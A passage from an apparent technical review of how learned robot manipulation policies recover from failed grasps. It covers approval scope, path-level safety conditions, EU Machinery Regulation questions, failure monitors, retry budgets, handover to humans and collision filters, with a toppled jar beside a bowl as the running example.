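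Both readings cover a retry or a regrasp with nothing else in reach. The result-only reading also covers pushing the jar against the wall and dragging it to the edge, but the ordinary-means reading covers neither, at least for a new owner. The ordinary-means reading is also stricter than the test for a new hazard, because it excludes harmless surprises such as moving a dry sponge.

The ordinary-means reading is the better default. A robot that wrongly assumes it lacks approval usually just asks a question and causes a delay, while one that wrongly assumes it has approval can break the bowl. The exception is when waiting is dangerous, such as when a pan of hot oil is slipping from the gripper.

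### What do approvers foresee?

The ordinary-means reading assumes that approvers can predict fairly accurately what the robot will do. Developers' experience suggests that approvers often don't foresee its recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues, like the Toronto student's team, trained their policy themselves but learned about its recoveries only by watching the robot. A user who sees one line of text presumably foresees less.

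A fairly cheap experiment could measure it. Researchers could show people the counter, the gripper and the subgoal, tell them that the jar has slipped, and ask them to list everything the robot might touch or move. They could then run the policy from that scene 100 times and calculate

foresight = contacts that people listed / contacts that occurred

If most people listed the countertop but only one in ten listed the bowl, their approval would not count as informed consent to pushing the bowl. Showing half the participants videos of earlier recoveries would test whether a short briefing solves the problem.

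### Why a subgoal constrains so little

A rollout is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where each state includes the positions of the robot and every object. A subgoal defines a set G of acceptable states and requires only that the last state belong to it:

s_T ∈ G

The subgoal doesn't constrain the states in between. If the policy chose among just three motions in each of 20 action chunks, there would be about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and the subgoal would exclude only those that end with the jar somewhere else.

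Most of the final state is unconstrained too, since G depends on the jar but not the bowl. Adding "and the bowl is where it was" would help, but the robot could still push the bowl aside and put it back, or hang the jar over the edge for a while. Ruling this out takes a condition on the whole path:

s_t ∈ S for every t from 0 to T

where S is the set of safe states.

*ManiGuard*, by Peng and colleagues, specifies safety conditions of this kind separately from each task's goal. Some are "always" rules like those in *SAFEMANIP*, which for the jar might include "the jar does not touch the bowl". Others are "weak until" rules, which require a condition to hold until some event happens, or throughout if it never does. An example is "the gripper stays closed until the shelf supports the jar". A violation of either kind of rule happens at a definite step, so a monitor can detect it immediately.

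### The jar subgoal with conditions on the path

A fuller approval might look like this. The numbers are only illustrative, and they assume a closed jar about 16 cm tall.

| Aspect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Result | The jar stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go |
| Contact | The gripper may touch the jar and the countertop, and the jar may touch the countertop and the shelf. Neither may touch anything else |
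| Region | No part of the jar passes the counter's front edge. After a drop, the jar never moves closer to that edge |
| Force | No contact exceeds 15 N |
| Orientation | Whenever the jar's lowest point is more than 10 cm above the counter, the jar is within 15° of upright |
| Attempts | At most three grasps, including the first |
| After a drop | The robot waits until the jar is still. It stops and asks for help if the jar is cracked, leaking or off the counter |

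Dragging the jar to the edge violates the region condition. Pushing it against the wall, even gently, violates the contact condition because neither the wall nor the bowl is on the list of allowed contacts. The regrasp satisfies the conditions if there is room for the fingers and the robot turns the jar upright before lifting it high.

It is less clear whether the conditions allow the retry. A retry at the old height only uses up an attempt. A retry a few centimetres lower starts within the conditions but breaks them if the jar rolls towards the edge. The conditions define which events are unacceptable, but the robot still needs a way to predict which motions will cause them.

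On a clear counter, the owner could add the wall to the permitted contacts, and the push might then survive as well.

*SafeVLA-Bench*, by Fan and colleagues, limits an object's tilt to 15° from its original orientation while the robot holds it off the surface. A toppled jar lies at about 90° to its original orientation, so regrasping and lifting it would break the limit at once. Pushing the jar upright against the wall wouldn't, because the robot isn't carrying it. Used alone, this rule would favour pushing, which is the recovery that endangers the bowl.

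Switching the rule off isn't a good solution either. Fan and colleagues exclude a rule from a whole task if any part of the task requires breaking it, and they acknowledge that this can miss violations in the other parts. In the jar example, excluding the rule would let the robot carry the jar upside down to the shelf. The 10 cm threshold in the table instead allows turning the jar near the counter and forbids it higher up.

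### What the conditions cost

The approval for the jar is now seven lines long instead of one. At that length, a plan with ten subgoals would have 70 lines. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take nearly 12 minutes, compared with under two minutes for the original plan. Few people would read every line every time, and if nobody reads the added lines, the bowl is no safer than if the person had approved the subgoal alone.

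Reusable rules would reduce the work. Fan and colleagues cover 58 tasks with eight rules and no handwritten exceptions for individual tasks. They assign each task one of seven templates, or two if it combines different kinds of action, and label objects where relevant, for example as "spillable". The templates and labels determine which rules apply. A household robot could work similarly, with the manufacturer setting the limits once and the user reviewing only the exceptions and naming the objects that matter. This division makes sense because most people know which objects they care about but not how much force would break them.

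Unfinished tasks are probably the larger drawback. If a robot had to stop for good at its first violation, its success rate would fall to the share of rollouts that are both successful and safe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the most successful kitchen policy in *SafeVLA-Bench*, would drop from 81.9% to 44.2%, and VLA-Adapter on the tabletop would drop from 97.6% to 80.6%.

Peng and colleagues' tasks are harder. Even after training on safe demonstrations, policies completed only 7.5–29.8% of rollouts safely, and in two of the six groups of tasks, no policy reached 2%. Robots could recover from some of these failures by backing off and trying again. But a ban on touching walls would make some tasks impossible, such as Zhou and Held's, in which the gripper couldn't pick up a flat box without pushing it against a wall.

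### When every success breaks a rule

Sometimes the rule itself may be wrong. For each task, Fan and colleagues calculated the share of each policy's successful rollouts that broke a condition, then took the lowest share. It was 100% for PickPlaceDrawerToCounter, a kitchen task in which the robot moves an object from a drawer to a counter, so every success by every policy was unsafe. The lowest share was 76.7% for moving an object from a counter to a cabinet and 57.1% for turning on a microwave. It was zero for 32 of the 58 tasks, so most of the conditions are realistic for most tasks.

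This measure is lenient because it takes the lowest share, so one policy with few violations is enough to bring it down. A figure of 100% is therefore hard to attribute to a single badly trained policy. However, as Fan and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the violation is unavoidable. The policies may have learned the same faulty behavior from similar demonstrations. A skilled operator could test this by steering the same simulated robot through the task. If the operator can stay within the limits, the policies are at fault. If several operators can't, the limits may be too strict, or the robot may be unsuited to the task.

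Fan and colleagues call the choice between relaxing the rule and keeping it a "specification decision". If the violation is a hard push against the drawer, for example, someone has to decide whether to allow it, and the answer may differ for a sturdy kitchen cabinet and an antique chest.

The general force rule in *SafeVLA-Bench* covers every contact, so switching it off to permit a push against the drawer would also permit a 300 N blow to a bowl. It would be safer to raise the limit only for contact between the arm and the drawer, and only while the robot is using the drawer.

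Someone also has to make this decision before the user approves the plan, because if no available policy can finish the task within the limits, the robot will always either fail or break the terms of its approval.

### Unspecified behaviour under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. One of its rules seems directly relevant to this problem. If machinery has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not cause it to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

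The regulation doesn't specify how narrowly to define the task, so an approval can again be read in two ways. Pushing a jar against the wall may be part of the task if the task is "put the jar on the shelf", but may not be if it is "pick up and place objects". The movement space is easier to apply because a manufacturer can keep the arm inside a set boundary, but any boundary that includes the counter also includes the bowl.

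The regulation bases a machine's intended use on the manufacturer's instructions, so the person who approves the plan probably doesn't define the task in the legal sense. A manufacturer could presumably describe the task broadly enough to include pushing and dragging, but it would then have to assess the risks of both.

Several other duties apply whether or not a machine is self-evolving. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the intended use and of misuse that could result from "readily predictable human behaviour", which could include reaching in to help a robot that looks stuck. The safety requirements also apply in "foreseeable abnormal situations", which surely include a dropped jar. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing unexpected starts and falling objects. A machine in automatic mode may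 restart by itself after a stop only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. These duties give manufacturers good reason to test recoveries, even if nobody regards recovery as part of the task.

The European Union also requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate what they are going to do and why. This is difficult for a policy that computes about a second of motion at a time, because it has no plan for the recovery to share. A separate monitor could at least announce that the jar has fallen and the robot is about to try again, giving a person the chance to object.

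The regulation's technical requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a chipped bowl matters mainly if someone could cut themselves on it. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It would normally cover a robot arm in a restaurant kitchen, but it is less clear whether a home robot counts as a household appliance.

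Technical standards add detail to these general duties. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers those robots and their installation, but not robots in homes. Following a standard is voluntary under the European Union's regulation. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. That presumption wouldn't extend to a recovery hazard that the standard doesn't address.

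### Does a fixed policy count as self-evolving?

Most policies in the experiments described so far stop learning before the robot starts work. Whether the "defined task" rule applies to them depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define.

The ordinary meaning of the word suggests a machine that changes during use. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the European Union's regulation, partly support this reading. They describe machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and risks that arise during a product's life from intended evolution of its behaviour. A policy with fixed weights doesn't evolve in this sense, although it may do surprising things in a new scene.

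Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broader meaning. It considers a system self-evolving if it is capable of learned, adaptive behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place, so a neural network with fixed weights counts. Intertek has a commercial interest in this interpretation because it sells compliance services, but the recitals also offer some support for it. They list data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons for concern about self-evolving safety systems, most of which apply equally to a fixed policy.

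Another recital exempts software from mandatory outside assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A fixed policy meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody programmed its recoveries.

The question is therefore unsettled. The rule's ordinary meaning slightly favours excluding fixed policies, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this, because the rule seems intended to limit behaviour such as unspecified recoveries.

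FAR, which updates a policy's weights between attempts, is a much clearer case of self-evolving behaviour. It would also have to meet a separate requirement to prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine generates itself.

Buyers who retrain a policy could also have to carry out a new conformity assessment. Whoever makes the change must do so if it creates a hazard that the manufacturer didn't plan for and the machine therefore needs significant new protective measures. A buyer who fine-tunes a robot on a few minutes of demonstrations may not realise this.

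Official guidance doesn't yet resolve the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission provisionally published four chapters of its own guide in autumn 2026. One chapter covers the section containing the "defined task" rule, but only its points on withstanding outside influences and keeping software logs. By October, the editorial group hadn't fully agreed on the part about AI-supported safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

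Even if a fixed policy counts as self-evolving, outside assessment is mandatory only for systems that also perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A policy that only moves jars wouldn't normally need that assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, leaves the "defined task" rule and its start date unchanged. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by August 2, 2028. But the amendment's recitals specify that an AI system doesn't have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product, and exclude systems intended only for purposes such as automation or convenience.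 The new requirements may therefore not apply to a policy that puts jars on shelves, even if one of its recoveries could injure someone.

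## How can recoveries be stopped, checked or limited?

A developer can make a robot give up after a failure, check a recovery before the robot carries it out, or pass every command through a filter that blocks collisions. Tests of these measures have mostly shown more completed tasks or fewer accidents, but each measure fails to address some hazards of recovery. For example, a limit on attempts doesn't make the first retry gentler, and a collision filter can't detect whether food has been on the floor.

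All three can be added to an existing policy, so they combine well with preference training on safety labels. That training makes dangerous proposals rarer but doesn't catch the ones that remain.

### Giving up on a failing attempt

Many policies keep no record of a missed grasp, so something outside the policy has to notice it. An early and still useful approach comes from Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*. They trained a value function, much like RECAP's, on the same successful demonstrations as the policy. If V is minus the estimated number of steps left, a robot that keeps pace with the demonstrators should gain k over any k steps. The robot is falling behind if

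V(now) − V(k steps ago) < k

Suppose the value function estimates that 100 steps remain. Twenty steps later, it should estimate 80. If it estimates 95, the robot has made only 5 steps of progress in 20, and the attempt is probably failing. The team's robot received 20 commands per second, so a k of 20 looks back one second. Because the estimates are noisy, the robot gives up only if an optimistic estimate of its progress, two standard deviations above the average, still falls short.

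The arm then withdraws and the policy generates several new action chunks, ten in simulation and three on the real arm. The robot executes the one that stays furthest from the positions where earlier attempts failed. This rule matters when the obvious approach can't work. In one simulated test, an invisible barrier blocked some of the places where the robot could grip a shower caddy. Without the rule, the robot often kept trying the blocked places.

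The full method raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real arm, with 20 real trials per condition. Timing also mattered: when Du and colleagues withdrew the arm at regular intervals, based on how long the demonstrators took, it did worse in all but one comparison. On the simulated lifting tasks, the full method cut the average time to success from 205 steps to 162, while it was 206 with regular withdrawals.

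Giving up early also reduces the time a jammed arm spends pressing. In a test with a cabinet door, the original policy often pushed on the handle too close to its pivot, where turning it takes excessive force, and got stuck. With the monitor, the arm pulled back and often pushed farther from the pivot on the next attempt.

However, the monitor measures only progress. If the robot shoves the jar towards the wall and the bowl slides along in front of it, the task is still advancing, so the monitor does not stop the robot. The rule for choosing the next attempt is likewise based only on where the arm failed before, and the position furthest from those failures may be right beside the bowl.

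### Detecting a lost object by force

A force sensor can detect some failures more directly than a camera. *FoRe* uses one policy to approach and grasp, one to carry and place, and one, learned from a simple lifting test, to retry. While the robot is carrying an object, a controller compares the measured force with the command to the gripper. If the command is still "hold" but the force has dropped to the level of an empty gripper, the object is gone, and the retry policy takes over. The carrying policy resumes once the force returns.

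The controller needs both force and command signals to distinguish drops from deliberate releases. In simulated tasks with a suction gripper, the full system succeeded 87.6% of the time. Success fell to 80.1% with force alone, because the controller misclassified deliberate releases as drops. With commands alone, it never detected a drop, and success fell to 74.3%.

These tests also give one of the few estimates of how much retrying improves the success rate. With retries disabled, the system succeeded 76.2% of the time. Retrying with the ordinary grasping policy raised this to 82.4%, and the dedicated retry policy raised it to 87.6%. The underlying policy alone succeeded 69.2% of the time, so 7 of the full system's 18.4 points of improvement came from changes other than retrying, such as training separate policies for grasping and carrying.

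On a real arm with a vacuum gripper, average success rose from 26.7% to 51.7% for one underlying policy and from 48.3% to 70.0% for another, with 40 trials in each of three groups of tasks. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Force feedback addresses the hazard of a robot continuing its plan after losing the object. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't detect a failed grasp in which the gripper never touches the object. It also doesn't show where the object went or whether it broke. The retry policy was trained in scenes where the object still stood in its original place, so a jar lying on its side would be outside its training data.

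The switching rules don't limit retries. They also make the arm start carrying as soon as it senses a load while the gripper is switched on. Someone who leans on the gripper while straightening the jar might produce that load and set the arm moving. This is an inference from the rules, and the experiments didn't test it. A developer could easily prevent it by requiring a person to confirm before the arm moves again.

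### Disagreement as a warning

RESETTLE, the system by Chen and colleagues, compares two action chunks computed from the same images and needs neither a force sensor nor a value function. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the differences between the two chunks on training data exceed it. When the difference exceeds the threshold at two decisions in a row, the robot executes a single corrective command towards a pose from a successful demonstration, then returns control to the policy.

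Computing the second chunk added no measurable delay, and each correction took about 84 milliseconds to compute. In 10,030 simulated tests with altered scenes, only 2.7% of the commands were corrections, and the success rate rose from 80.2% to 84.6% for a policy called QwenPI. On a real arm, the average score over four tasks rose from 66.7% to 78.8% for QwenPI and from 86.3% to 92.9% for a second policy, with 20 trials per task.

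As a way of noticing failure, though, disagreement works much better for some policies than for others:

| Policy | Failed runs with a warning | Successful runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| QwenPI | 78–100% | 9–43% |
| FastWAM | 42–75% | 8–13% |
| LDA | 47% | 30% |
| SmolVLA | 24% | 8% |

The ranges cover seven kinds of change to the scene, such as different lighting or a moved camera. For SmolVLA, three-quarters of the failed runs produced no warning.

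Chen and colleagues describe seven failures that QwenPI's monitor missed. In one, the robot knocked a bowl out of position while putting cream cheese into it. In others, it put butter down outside the basket or picked up the wrong object. The two chunks matched each time, because a policy can be consistently wrong. The monitor would also raise no alarm while a policy steadily pushed the ceramic bowl along the counter.

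The system's disagreement score leaves another gap. For arms that the policy steers by hand position, the score compares only the direction and distance of the movement, not rotation or the gripper. Two chunks that move the hand to the same place therefore count as agreeing, even if one of them opens the gripper and drops the jar.

Comparing two separately trained policies might catch more, but it requires training and running a second policy. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) distinguishes such comparisons from scores based on one policy, which mainly reflect the spread of that policy's predictions. If a policy has learned to grip a jar from either side, its predictions will vary even though both grips are fine. Separately trained policies are more likely to differ where the training data don't determine what to do, as with a jar on its side.

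The monitor also gives false alarms. With noisy camera images, QwenPI succeeded in 86.2% of its runs without help, and the monitor gave a warning in 43% of those and in 99% of the failures. About 73% of the runs with a warning would therefore have succeeded anyway. This many false alarms is tolerable if a warning leads to one small correction, but not if the owner has to come to the kitchen each time.

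Even small corrections can reduce success if they are too frequent. When the team lowered the threshold so that 15% of the training differences exceeded it, the success rate with noisy images fell to 79.5%, lower than with no recovery system. The same change helped when the arm started from an unusual pose, so no single threshold was best for every situation.

### How to set a retry budget

After noticing a failure, the robot must try again or stop. A retry budget is a fixed limit on attempts, time or force, after which the robot must stop or ask for help. Limits differ greatly between experiments. Du and colleagues allowed 20 withdrawals per simulated episode, although nearly all episodes used fewer than four. Hao and colleagues allowed five attempts in simulation and three on a real robot.

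These limits suit experiments that measure success. A household robot's limit should also depend on what it might break. One approach is to compare the next attempt with the cost of calling a person. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, h the chance that it causes harm, A the cost of interrupting someone, and C the cost of the harm. Another attempt is worthwhile roughly when

p × A > h × C

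The earlier formula gives the total risk of a series of attempts. This rule covers only the next attempt, so it can incorporate what the failures so far have revealed about the jar.

Suppose again that half of all toppled jars are easy to pick up, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the bowl, and the owner would put up with ten interruptions to save it. C is then ten times A, so p must be above 10%.

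| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Try again? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | Yes |
| 2 | 15% | Yes |
| 3 | 11% | Yes |
| 4 | 8% | No |

The budget is four attempts. After that, the risk to the bowl outweighs the nuisance of asking.

The answer depends on the inputs. If the bowl is an heirloom, and breaking it would be as bad as 30 interruptions, p must exceed 30%, and the robot should ask before its first attempt. If each failure also doubles the chance of harm because the jar rolls closer to the bowl, the robot should make at most two attempts. If nothing breakable is within reach, the budget only has to limit wasted time.

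These probabilities are invented, but a developer could measure them by running simulated tests from saved failures and recording success and harm separately for the first, second and third attempts. An average over all attempts would hide how the probabilities change from one attempt to the next, which the budget is meant to account for.

The retry counter has to sit outside the policy, because a policy without memory can't track how many attempts it has made. The counter should go up every time the gripper closes on the object, and reset only when the subgoal is complete. If it reset whenever the robot briefly lifted the object, a robot that kept lifting and dropping it would never reach the retry limit.

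Counting attempts also won't catch an arm that presses continuously without letting go. Separate limits on time and force can cover this case. For example, the robot might have to back off after pressing with more than 15 newtons of force for two seconds, even if it has three attempts left.

Finally, the developer has to decide how the robot stops. Usually it can open its gripper, withdraw and wait, but if its fingertip is keeping a jar from falling off the counter, it should pull the jar back first.

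A retry budget takes very little computing time, but the robot completes fewer tasks. In the jar example, it would leave a little over two in five jars for the owner to pick up. A budget also gives only crude protection, because the robot may shove the bowl on its first attempt.

### Handing over to a person

A robot can also stop and wait for help before it fails. A Technical University of Munich press release, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026), describes a VLA that assesses whether it can do its task. If it is uncertain, the robot stops, and a researcher works through the movement with it. The system then trains on the new data. According to Ralf Römer, who co-leads the team, concentrating on these uncertain situations reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

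The system stores each new skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that learning it doesn't degrade the old skills. *CLARE* (2026), a continual learning method, likewise adds adapters and selects among them automatically. Adapters help with safety review because an engineer can see which part of the model has changed. But a new adapter can still change how the robot recovers, so the engineer should repeat the tests with toppled jars after adding one.

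The release presents the robot's readiness to stop as a safety benefit, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for how often the robot stops unnecessarily or carries on when it should have stopped. The saving of up to 20% applies to training and does not measure a reduction in accidents.

Stopping the robot when its policy is uncertain mainly addresses hazards in unfamiliar scenes, such as the first time it encounters a jar lying near the edge. It does much less to prevent harmful motions that are common in the training data. If the data contain many recoveries in which the robot pushes objects aside, the policy's uncertainty about pushing the bowl may be too low to trigger a stop.

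Whether a robot asks for help at the right time depends heavily on how its uncertainty is measured. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents R2-VLA, which either acts by itself or asks for help, and tests three signals for choosing between them: how closely the current images match stored demonstrations, how widely the policy's proposed actions vary, and a separate learned predictor of uncertainty. The learned predictor gave the best balance between completing tasks and avoiding excessive requests for help. This fits the weakness of RESETTLE's warnings, which also depend on how widely a policy's proposed actions vary.

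Even with a reliable signal for when to ask for help, a robot can interrupt people too often. Suppose a household robot attempts 50 subgoals a day and fails at 10% of them on the first attempt. It would interrupt its owner five times a day if it asked after every failure, but only once if it could safely fix four of the five itself. A person who receives too many requests may start approving them without looking.

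A useful request would describe both the failure and the proposed recovery, such as "The jar has fallen over. May I push it against the wall?" The handover would then let someone who can see the bowl approve the new action. A system with named recoveries could produce such a request.

After a failure, the robot should stay still until the owner has stepped back and pressed a button, because the owner may reach in to help. The stop should not depend on the policy that failed.

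### Checking a recovery before the robot moves

The measures described so far control whether the robot tries again, without checking the recovery it is about to attempt. CoRe checks the recovery using imagined rollouts, which predict what would happen if the robot carried it out. CoRe can therefore reject a bad recovery before it causes damage.

Of 100 episodes with CoRe, 5 ended in a collision or an emergency stop, compared with 21 for the baseline. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the true rate with CoRe could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The measure also combines collisions, which no safety system prevented, with emergency stops, which may mean that a safety system worked just in time.

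Planning slows recovery. It took a median of 9.7 seconds, during which a policy that executes 0.4 seconds of motion at a time would get through about 24 action chunks. If a jar is lying still on the counter, a ten-second delay is acceptable if it prevents a broken bowl. But a jar rolling at 10 centimetres per second would travel almost a metre in that time, and a pan slipping out of the gripper would hit the floor before the robot had a plan.

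The delay can also make the prediction out of date. If someone moves the bowl or reaches for the jar while the robot is planning, the recovery it chose may no longer be safe. Before it starts moving, the robot should compare the current scene with the one it planned for, and it should keep checking while it moves.

Imagined rollouts are well suited to hazards that depend on geometry and contact, such as pushing the jar into the bowl or dragging it over the edge. They are less useful for hazards that depend on properties the model leaves out. For example, a model that represents the jar as solid and unbreakable will predict no damage from a hard push against the wall. How rollouts are scored matters as much as what they predict. DGAC's model could probably predict that a bowl would slide, but its ranking did not penalise that. A planner could check the conditions on the jar's path, such as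 staying away from the front edge, which are more specific than success.

Recova has a set of named recoveries. After using one, it mainly checks whether the scene is fit for another attempt at the task. If none of the recoveries fits the failure, it calls a human. Its reported success rates range from 77.5% to 87.5% in tests that included real robots.

A failed attempt can change the robot's surroundings, a hazard that a scene check addresses but a retry budget does not. If a jar has fallen on its side, the robot would have to stand it up before trying the original grasp again. Otherwise, it could keep closing its fingers at the height of an upright jar.

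This approach doesn't make the recovery skill itself safe, because a learned skill could still stand the jar up by pushing it past the bowl. The call for a human also depends on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor misclassifies a cracked jar as toppled, the system will find a skill that seems to fit and won't call a human.

FastHarness reviews action chunks, which are much shorter than whole recoveries. Frequent review leaves less time for a mistake to develop, but a reviewer that can reject bad motions may still be unable to supply a good one. In one task, the robot still failed after 20 reviews.

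That case suggests that reviews should count towards the retry budget. Otherwise, a policy that keeps proposing the same shove gets many chances to have it accepted. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous chunks, and its errors are independent. If the policy proposes 20 dangerous chunks, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

In practice, a reviewer's errors won't be independent. If it flags a particular shove as dangerous once, it will probably do so again, but it may miss a different dangerous shove every time. Whether or not the errors are independent, a high detection rate per chunk isn't enough to make a long series of attempts safe.

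A short chunk can also look harmless when it is part of an unsafe recovery. Moving the jar 2 cm towards the edge is fine once, but not ten times in a row. To catch this, a reviewer needs to know where the jar started or have a fixed boundary that the jar must not cross.

### Filtering the motion

A safety filter works at the level of individual commands. It doesn't judge the recovery at all, and intervenes only if a command would break a rule, such as keeping the arm away from an obstacle. A common version limits how fast the arm may approach:

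approach speed ≤ α × distance to the obstacle

With α set to 2 per second, an arm 10 cm from the bowl may approach it at up to 20 cm per second, and an arm 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. The limit reaches zero at the bowl, so an arm that follows it exactly never touches the bowl. If the policy's command exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command within the limit.

Filters suit unscripted recoveries because they apply the same rule whether the robot is retrying, regrasping or doing something its developers have never seen, so nobody has to predict the recovery in advance. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) argues that policies need this protection because imitation learning reproduces demonstrated behaviour but doesn't enforce safety while the robot is running. Even a policy that imitates its demonstrations very well can't guarantee safe execution.

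AEGIS, a safety filter for vision-language-action models (VLAs), changes where the robot goes and can push it into states unfamiliar to the policy, which then behaves erratically. Small errors grow in imitation learning for the same reason, but here the filter causes the first deviation.

The filter would still block a collision with the bowl. But a policy that behaves erratically might drop the jar or swing it around, and a rule about the distance to the bowl doesn't prevent either. The filter could prevent one accident but start a recovery that leads to another.

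Intervention-robust training is meant to fix this with more diverse demonstrations, which cover more of the states that a filter might push the policy into. Like DAgger and RaC, it trains the policy on states outside the usual path. It seems promising for the bowl, because a demonstrator can easily show the robot how to reach the jar from either side. It will help less if the filter intervenes in scenes that the demonstrations still don't cover, which probably include a toppled jar beside a bowl.

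Developers should also test the policy and the filter together, in situations that activate the filter. They can learn little from a hundred safe rollouts without the filter about what the policy does after the filter has moved the robot somewhere new. Rollouts on a clear counter may never activate the filter, even if developers run a hundred of them.

A safety filter can raise task success by preventing a collision that would have ruined the task, or lower it by blocking the only motion that would have finished the task. VLPSA, another safety filter, had a mixed effect on task success. Filters are particularly likely to restrict recoveries, because recoveries often begin close to other objects. If the jar has come to rest against the bowl, a filter that keeps the gripper 5 cm from the bowl also keeps it away from the jar.

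When a filter blocks a motion, the policy may keep commanding it or hover close to the hazard, as in Cao and colleagues' tests near the battery terminals. The filter therefore also needs a retry budget. After a few seconds of blocked commands, the robot should back away and either choose a different recovery or ask for help.

A filter needs accurate data on what to avoid and how large the robot is. After a regrasp, the jar may stick out sideways from the gripper by 10 cm or more. A filter that models the arm but not the jar would let the jar hit the bowl while the gripper stayed at a safe distance. The developer would have to update the filter's model of the held object after every new grip, which is hardest just after a failure, when the grip is least predictable.

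A filter that keeps objects a minimum distance apart also doesn't limit force, and some recoveries need contact. To push the jar upright against the wall, the robot has to let the two touch. The filter must therefore make an exception for them, and only a force limit then protects the glass.

Some hazards involve no forbidden motion. If a slice of bread falls on the floor, the robot can pick it up gently, carry it back without touching anything and put it on the plate. A collision filter and a force limit would allow every command, and a check that the bread is on the plate would pass. To prevent this, the system needs a record of what happened to the bread and a rule about what to do next, for example that food that has touched the floor must be thrown away or handed to a person to deal with.
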